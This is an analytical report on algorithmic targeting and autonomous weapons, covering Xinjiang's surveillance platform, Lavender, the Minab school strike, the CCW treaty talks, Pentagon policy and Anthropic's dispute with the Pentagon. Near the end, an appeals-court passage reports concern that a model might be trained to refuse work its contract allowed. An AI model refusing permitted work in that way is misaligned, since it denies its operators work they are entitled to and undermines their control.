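Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officers use to communicate with the surveillance platform and had a security company reverse engineer it for the report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The app treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. The platform also flagged people who used more electricity than normal, used a phone registered to someone else, or left their home area without police permission. Officers had to investigate people simply because a relative had a new phone number. The researchers had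 no login and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they learned what kinds of behaviour it flagged but not exactly how the central system compiled its lists.

According to a leaked government bulletin from June 2017, obtained by ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons" in one week. Police sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested 706, together about two-thirds of those named. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that these people came from just four areas in southern Xinjiang and that police put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance.

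The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said the facilities were vocational training centres and had helped end terrorist attacks in the region. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, judged the leaked papers authentic because they matched the official templates exactly.

It is hard to say how many of the 15,683 people were flagged by mistake. In the sense used for weapons, a detention is an error only if the authorities would reverse it once they knew the facts. If they knew that someone had only used WhatsApp and wanted to detain that person anyway, the platform worked as designed, however unjust the result.

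Much of the evidence suggests that the system worked as designed. If it had sought only violent extremists and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people, one check of all 13 million would have produced about 13,000 false positives. The bulletin lists nearly twice that many people in one week, from only part of the region. In an analysis of a leaked list from Aksu, reposted by IFEX, Human Rights Watch concluded that police had detained the vast majority of people the platform flagged for lawful, non-violent behaviour. Officers also had written official instructions that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken".

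But real errors also occurred. ICIJ reports that some people on the weekly list had died and that others were using their identity cards. The bulletins discussed such problems and possible solutions, which suggests that officials cared about at least some kinds of accuracy.

A single case can involve both error and policy. For example, a faulty electricity meter could lead officers to search a home, where they might find an app banned by policy and detain its user for having it. The rules also gave officials little reason to look for mistakes. According to ICIJ, the leaked papers required police to make arrests unless they could rule out their suspicions. The officials' own app also scored them on how well they carried out their tasks.

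Errors may even have served the policy in Xinjiang. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argued that investigations that seem random help a government rule by fear, because people cannot tell what is safe. A lower error rate would spare innocent people unnecessary stops in London, but in Xinjiang it might only help police find more people who had done nothing violent.

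### Lavender and related systems in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described how the Israeli army used Lavender, software that marks people as suspected militants. Their investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, according to a repost by Progressive Hub. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reports the officers as saying that the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war.

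The army did not require officers to check why the software had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source, quoted by Longreads (2024), said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. This check could catch a woman on the list, but it could not show whether the software had marked the wrong man. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

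The investigation also reported that the army knew that about 10 per cent of the people Lavender marked were marked by mistake. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly on it. In a population of roughly 2.2 million, this is a false-positive rate of less than 0.2 per cent, which could make the system seem very accurate.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It said its systems helped analysts cross-reference intelligence and that analysts had to verify each target independently. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, because software that combines intelligence could also produce a ranked list of suspects. But the claim that analysts verified each target contradicts the officers' account of 20-second approvals.

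Other systems reportedly increased the danger of mistakes on the list. According to The Conversation, one called Where's Daddy? alerted the army when people marked by Lavender went home, often to their families. Another, Habsora, also known as The Gospel, proposed buildings to bomb. The officers said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking Hamas member, Nordot reports. Attacking one wrongly marked man at home could therefore kill a whole family without exceeding that limit.

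The public accounts do not show how many people the army killed because Lavender had wrongly marked them. A strike on the right person can also kill many civilians, and the army knowingly accepted civilian deaths as a matter of policy, not through error.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

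The mistake began with an outdated record in which the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the school building as a military target. The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, satellite pictures showed that the school had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and given playgrounds. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds that targeting officials used satellite pictures about seven years old.

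The wrong label then entered Maven, a military system that uses AI to combine more than 150 kinds of data. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, helped cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and the school became a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

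CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, better warnings alone might not have saved the school. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven or if staff in different offices saw different information.

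The officials also blamed the rush to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and deep cuts to the teams that try to prevent civilian deaths. Central Command, which carried out the strike, had reduced its team from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the school. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

Overreliance on AI was one of several causes of the strike on the school, according to people involved in the investigation, but the evidence does not establish that AI chose the school or caused the strike by itself. The database was wrong long before Maven processed it, and officers could have made the same mistake with a paper list. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions reports that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped with the first 1,000 attacks, but does not link Claude to the choice of the school.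 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that people approved the strike, according to Particle's *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

It is also unclear how many other entries in the database were out of date. If 1 per cent of the first 1,000 targets had outdated labels, American forces would have attacked ten wrong sites in a day. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, though these were not necessarily wrong targets.

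UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report. According to NDTV, the Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but human approval did not prevent this strike. In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Pentagon also anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people only monitor it. If the Minab strike had been planned at the same pace with such a system, the person monitoring it would have had even less time to question an old label.

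### Leaks, interviews and denials as evidence

The leaked Xinjiang bulletin is strong evidence that mass detentions followed the platform's lists, because officials wrote it for each other and did not expect the public to read it. But it covers only one week in 2017, which may have been unusual. Multiplying its figures by 52 would give about 1.3 million flagged people a year, which could be far too high or count the same people repeatedly.

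The main evidence on Lavender comes from interviews with six anonymous officers. They had first-hand experience, but they may have seen only part of the system, and outsiders cannot judge their motives. Many news outlets repeated their claims, which can look like independent confirmation. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 also shared the accounts with The Guardian. The Guardian could check whether the accounts were consistent, but it relied on the same officers.

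The officials who described the Minab investigation were also anonymous. An official may blame the software to protect a commander, or emphasise the cuts to civilian protection because they opposed them. Satellite pictures support the officials' account of the changes to the school, which makes that part more credible. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven is harder to check without the Pentagon's full report. Officials said in September that the report had been almost complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released it.

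Official denials are most useful when they are specific. Palantir's denial that its software was at fault does not contradict the claim that officers expected too much from it. China's broader claim that the documents were fabricated conflicts with their format and with much of what former detainees have described. A government could answer such allegations more convincingly by publishing how many people its system flagged, how many cases officials reviewed and how many flags they overturned.

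Even the detailed figures from London come from the police who run the cameras. The figures also don't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed, because the police would have to know those people had been there.

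## The international negotiations on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules. In September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a list of elements that a future agreement could contain. In November, the parties' Review Conference, held every five years, agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but left open whether it will be legally binding.

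### From the first talks to the September report

The talks began informally. In 2016 the parties decided to set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else.

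The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, working from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Progress was slow at first, and Varella (2024), in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*, complained that a minority of states was getting its way again. But support for moving to negotiations grew quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 42 states behind a joint call in September 2025. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that the number passed 70 in March 2026. By September it was 76, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Of these states, 70 were parties to the CCW, more than half of its 128 parties.

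A majority is not enough under the consensus rule, as the expert group's final week showed. On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair presented a new draft that omitted a much-revised paragraph. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations could not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. The softer "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have, so he deleted the whole paragraph. Austria regretted the deletion, saying the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things.

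The group's report is dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. On the evening of the 4th, the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. He summarised the result a week later at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides another automatic transcript for that meeting. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, confirm that humanitarian law applies to it, and require "control and human judgment" to comply with the law. They also list ways to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and measures on accountability.

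Human Rights Watch says that references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability had been removed by then, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. Brazil noted that every earlier version had mentioned predictability, reliability and traceability. Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations. The report itself recommended only that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group might continue, not that negotiations begin.

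### How the November mandate lost its binding commitment

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within one year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing The Guardian, says more than 100 states wanted a new law. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that only about a dozen states supported the one-year plan, while a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

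The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that day. Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. The objection forced the states to continue informally, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. On Thursday, Russia also demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons.

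Meanwhile, the proposed mandate became weaker with almost every draft. The table follows Løvold's account.

| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
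| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The session ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press story on WFTV. Campaigners called the mandate watered-down. Both descriptions are fair, since states now have a deadline to produce something but can meet it with a non-binding document.

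Reports differ on how responsible Russia was. According to Bot Mutiny, The Guardian attributes the collapse to Russian objections. The Associated Press says advocacy groups accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language but blamed Russia for most of the week's obstruction. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, gives both countries equal prominence in his headline and describes both as gradually weakening the text. But the details he gives suggest Russia was more responsible. In his account, Russia rejected the word "negotiate" after midnight, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

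Most likely, Russia made the decisive objections at the end and the United States had helped to weaken the text earlier. The United States had also suggested a five-year negotiating period, according to Head Topics. The consensus rule makes it hard to tell how many other governments also wanted the proposal to fail, because a state that dislikes a proposal can stay silent if it expects Russia to block it. If China or Israel stayed silent at 3:30 a.m., that would be poor evidence that either would have accepted a treaty.

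### What governments said they wanted

Governments' reasons are clearer from the September preparatory meeting, where delegations explained them in formal statements. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. It said that humanitarian law already applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how its people control them.

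The United States did not reject an instrument outright. It wanted a multi-year mandate with more meetings and subgroups on legal and technical questions, and it proposed that states voluntarily share how they follow the law when using these weapons. It had been more openly resistant in March, when it refused the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella. It found the phrase in the September report, "control and human judgment", acceptable, perhaps because "human" no longer describes "control".

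India wanted to continue deliberations without stigmatising the technology or impeding research, and said that countries face different security situations. China supported developing new rules but insisted on a mandate acceptable to everyone. Israel stressed that the report did not prejudge any future agreement. Ukraine has reasons both to support and to oppose restrictions, since Russian weapons threaten its people and its own army relies on drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. In 2025 it was among the states that insisted on the word "lethal".

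The states that wanted negotiations mostly argued that more discussion would waste time. Austria said that another discussion mandate would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week. Panama proposed meeting for at most five days if the parties only wanted to repeat the previous ten years' discussions. Norway was more flexible about the result and was ready to combine binding rules with guidelines. France also sought support for such a combination in November.

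### Whether existing law is enough

Both sides accept that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. A commander who sends one into a crowded market, knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians, already breaks the law. Russia concludes that new bans would add nothing. Supporters of a treaty reply that the general rules leave too much open to interpretation. Two governments could both promise to take feasible precautions, yet one could let a weapon search for targets for 20 minutes and the other for nine hours. Austria warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

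It makes sense to leave some of this open, because a single worldwide time limit would be crude. Nine hours over empty sea may endanger fewer civilians than ten minutes over a city. But a treaty could require the commander to set a time limit, an area and a type of target for every mission. This would add a specific requirement to the general duty and give investigators a written order to compare with what the weapon did.

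Some governments also object to terms such as "human control" because they do not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan answered in March that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present-day problems, not whether its wording is old. This seems right, because the law could hardly respond to new weapons if new rules could use only old terms. But it doesn't show that "human control" is clear enough to be a legal requirement, since the term could be read to include or exclude an officer who approves each strike in a few seconds.

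The United States and India argue instead that states need more time because the technology and the legal questions are difficult. *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis listed by the Lieber Institute at West Point, finds that the September report does little more than repeat existing law. Extra time is useful if governments use it to test weapons and compare methods, but they don't need to finish this work before they negotiate. Norway pointed out that technical experts met alongside the diplomats during the CCW negotiations on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s.

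Delay is also a problem because weapons are harder to ban once armies have bought them. Liu (2025) predicted in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that negotiations might not start until after 2026, even if the expert group reached consensus. That is what happened, and during those years Ukraine began fitting its drones with AI guidance on a large scale.

Russia claims that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful, which may be true of some of them. This is an argument against a total ban, but the main proposals would not ban all autonomous weapons.

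Military advantage is probably the hardest objection to answer. A government may prefer that nobody have autonomous weapons that hunt people, yet fear most that only its enemy will have them. Singapore said that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. Supporters can reply that the parties would still restrain their own forces, and that a clear rule might make other states more cautious about using a banned weapon openly. But neither effect would protect a country from an enemy that ignored the rule, so a government facing such an enemy would have reason to doubt that it should join.

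This fear is worse because autonomous weapons are hard to verify. An inspector can't see from outside what a weapon can do, and a software update can change its capabilities. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Without these, a foreign inspector would find it very difficult to confirm that a drone always waits for a person's approval.

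Partial checks are still possible. Inspectors could count launchers or confirm how much ammunition a drone carries without reading its code, and investigators could examine a weapon's logs after an attack. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons works without inspectors. Lack of verification is therefore a weak reason to reject any rule, though it is a stronger reason not to rely on the rule to prevent a surprise attack.

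The case for new law seems strongest for software changes. Weapons normally undergo legal review before entering service, but a later update can give them new targets or new ways to fail. Ireland regretted that the September report had dropped the need for legal reviews after modification, and France wanted to return to the subject. Even the United States listed when and how to review modifications among the questions that needed more work.

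### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as those whose effects a commander can't predict or limit. The second would allow other autonomous weapons under conditions, for instance on testing, targets and human supervision.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants two rules that the September report doesn't contain. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the organisation finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. Its August working paper mentions wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. A sensor might detect a soldier's outline but not that the soldier is trying to surrender.

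Its second rule would restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon arrives. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object in that time.

A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal under this proposal. A Harpy that attacks only military radars could also remain legal if its operators met the other conditions. A drone that searches by itself for people, or for any lorry that might be carrying ammunition, would be illegal. A person could still choose a particular lorry and attack it with a guided weapon.

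These two rules would also reduce the harm from a shared flaw, although a faulty model can still mistake a tractor for a tank. The chair's earlier drafts included the limit to objects that are military by nature, but that limit was gone by July 2026.

### Whether the texts would stop a failure from spreading

The September elements mainly concern whether people can use a given weapon lawfully. The chair's summary includes no limit on how many weapons of one type a state may operate or how many may share the same software, and no rule for what should happen when two opposing systems meet. A state could therefore deploy 10,000 copies of a weapon that satisfies every requirement, all with the same undiscovered flaw.

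Even the stronger July draft might have allowed a fleet whose drones would all fail at once. It required a weapon's functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and a drone that rarely fails might meet that standard whether or not the rest of its fleet would fail with it. A better requirement for fleets would be to test how one drone's failure is linked to failures in the others.

The July draft also banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects a commander cannot anticipate and limit. A lawyer might have argued that this ban covered a very large fleet, because nobody can anticipate the effects of 1,000 drones after testing only a few. That argument would have been uncertain, and it is weaker now. Brazil, which considers the ban part of existing law, said the final report fell short of recognising it.

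The report is weaker than the December 2025 draft on weapons that learn after deployment. Norway regretted that the final text does not require a person to authorise important changes to a weapon's mission and targets. That omission matters mostly for future systems, but the lack of reviews after modification matters now because armies already update their weapons' software.

In its 2023 report, the group said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. In September 2026, Türkiye interpreted the elements as permitting autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. These limits could include an area or a time, but under this interpretation, the commander decides how large the area is. The ICRC complained at the preparatory meeting that the report restates general principles instead of giving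 weapon developers and users the specific guidance they need.

The American proposal for voluntary exchanges could slightly reduce the risk of flash war, since rivals might explain how they supervise their automated defences. But an exchange about legal practice might not reveal how either side's software reacts to an attack. Agreed no-entry zones would probably help more, and states could set them up without agreeing on a definition of autonomy.

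The elements mostly exclude decision-support systems. An agreement with this scope would not have covered Lavender as Israeli officers described it, or the use of Maven before the strike on the school in Minab. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) refers to the use of military AI in Gaza and Iran while arguing for a treaty. But a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave most of that danger in place, because its rules would apply only if the software and a weapon together could carry out an attack without a person.

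The final text also does not cover domestic policing. Human Rights Watch says its scope was narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. It would not cover a police camera network, even if the network led to thousands of wrongful arrests, or a police drone that fired by itself in peacetime. The Red Cross warns that police could end up using autonomous weapons built to target people, although human rights law allows lethal force in policing only as a last resort. The removal of references to development is regrettable partly because a ban on developing such weapons would reduce that risk at its source.

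### Routes around the consensus rule

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so Russia can't block them alone. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned* describes a report in which Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged the Assembly to take up autonomous weapons alongside the existing talks. He argued that the Assembly is the most inclusive body and can consider a wide range of issues, which could include policing and decision-support systems. He also set the end of 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement.

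The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, however, and it has been cautious so far. Stop Killer Robots called the Assembly's 2025 resolution "a modest approach" because it supported the CCW group's work without calling for treaty negotiations. Before the 2026 session, the campaign urged states to declare at the Assembly's disarmament committee in October and November that they intended to start negotiating. A vote there can still show how isolated the opponents are.

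Governments have also held summits on responsible military AI, first in The Hague in 2023 and then in Seoul in 2024. These cover more than weapons, so they could deal with the target lists that the CCW talks leave out. About 60 countries endorsed the nonbinding document from Seoul, but China did not. Such summits are more useful for sharing testing methods than for restraining unwilling governments.

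The CCW itself has a procedure that can start without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65 of the 128 parties. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough, but the proposal would fail if six of them changed their minds. Some might. South Africa, for example, wants a negotiating mandate but also wants to keep all states involved. Article 8 also says that such a conference adopts protocols in the same way as the convention was adopted, which was by consensus in 1980, so Russia could attend and claim that it still had a veto.

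That leaves a treaty outside the CCW, which Løvold now considers the only serious option. States that could not get a full ban on anti-personnel mines through the CCW negotiated one separately in 1997, and a ban on cluster munitions followed the same route in 2008. Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty. Members can also leave when a threat grows, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do with the mine treaty in 2025 because they feared Russia.

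India, South Korea and South Africa warned in September against splitting the talks between several forums, and Russia called other forums counterproductive. Their concern has some merit, because a treaty without the major military powers would not restrain the forces most likely to fight a flash war. But it could still prevent failures within the countries that joined if they agreed to test shared software and review every important update.

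## National rules and company limits

There is no binding treaty, so national laws, military policies and suppliers' contracts determine how carefully governments test automated systems and who can stop them. The best-known military policy on autonomous weapons is American, and in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". This does not mean constant control, as Just Security explains. An officer could meet this standard by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then launching a weapon that finds targets by itself. Contrary to common belief, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in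 the loop for every attack. American diplomats defended the vague wording in 2016 by arguing that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

The other requirements are more specific. Developers have to test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Trained operators must have clear steps for switching its functions on and off. When the software changes, testers have to repeat earlier tests to check that the safety features still work.

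Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A new version of an approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

Armed drones classed as semi-autonomous do not need the senior review, provided they do not choose new targets if they lose contact with their operators. This condition is close to Scharre's fail-safe rule, and it prevents one jammer from turning a whole group of these drones into autonomous weapons. It does not apply to weapons that officials have approved as autonomous.

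A Just Security article infers from the directive that American forces are not currently authorised to use fully autonomous weapons for attack. That may be true, but the directive does not settle it, because officials can approve such a weapon through the review. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have been reviewed.

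### The order to revise it

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack, but did not release it to the public. Bloomberg described it in June, in a report NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to a new chapter on the future, the speed of war and enemies' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal problems, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

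A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice, while the chapter concerns what may come later.

On 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. One stated aim of the memorandum is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI.

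Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or shorter testing could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also pointed out that a country might close its bases or airspace to American forces after such an incident, which would give an enemy a reason to trigger one. One manipulated drone could then weaken American forces across a region even if no technical fault spread. He asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

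There are good reasons to update the directive regularly. A writer in Just Security wants it to cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and suggests that autonomy may in future lie more in networks of machines than in any single weapon. But faster testing would make rare shared flaws harder to find. If a flaw made a fleet fail in one mission out of 1,000, testers would have about a 39 per cent chance of seeing it in 500 missions, but only about 10 per cent in 100.

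No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. A law passed in 2023 requires it to notify Congress's defence committees, but not the public, within 30 days of changing the directive. So nobody outside the government can tell whether the 2023 safeguards still apply in full. The Pentagon is moving ahead with its Autonomous Warfare Command and plans to discuss new purchasing powers for it with Congress by 31 December, according to Vincent.

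### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The directive governs the military, but a supplier can also limit how the military uses its product, as Anthropic tried to do with its language model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

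Anthropic refused to allow autonomous warfare, saying that Claude could not yet do it reliably and that mistakes could be very serious. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine millions of these records far faster than analysts can.

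The government held that the law and the military chain of command should decide how forces use their tools. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit any lawful use. He later told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns and would not hold a "veto" over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued that military users face uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. For instance, a commander planning an operation may not know whether the supplier considers part of it forbidden. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

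On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, ordered its products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days, and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

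Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that it had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government and had given it no fair chance to respond first. She also found that the designation violated the statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. As evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, she noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before the designation, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating afterwards.

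On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation.

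The two statutes define the risk differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that § 3252 requires sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The appeals case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, even when the intentions are good. The definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

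The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the difference between the statutes does not explain that disagreement. The appeals majority stressed that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, when the company's views on AI safety were well known, and kept negotiating after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the subject in January. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin gave more weight to what officials said when they acted, including their complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

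The disagreement is partly about what a supplier can do to software it has already delivered. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic had no hidden access to Claude once it was running on a national security system. The appeals majority worried that the company might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. Both points can be right, because a supplier that cannot change the installed version can still train the next one differently. The Pentagon could test each new version for unwanted refusals before installing it, though the tests might miss refusals that occur only in unusual situations.

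On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, based on only three earlier cases. Both rulings still stood at that point.

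### What other developers allow

Other large developers have loosened their limits. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026. The contract language it published permits all lawful uses but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't always require such control, this clause is narrower than Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so loosening the directive later would not change the contract's limits. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, which would make them hard to use in a drone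 that must work without a radio link.

A single company's refusal does little to prevent a failure from spreading if the military can buy a similar model elsewhere. It could also leave the military with fewer independent models, which would make shared mistakes more likely. Refusals would matter more if every capable supplier insisted on the same terms, but the January 2026 order directed Pentagon officials not to accept such terms.

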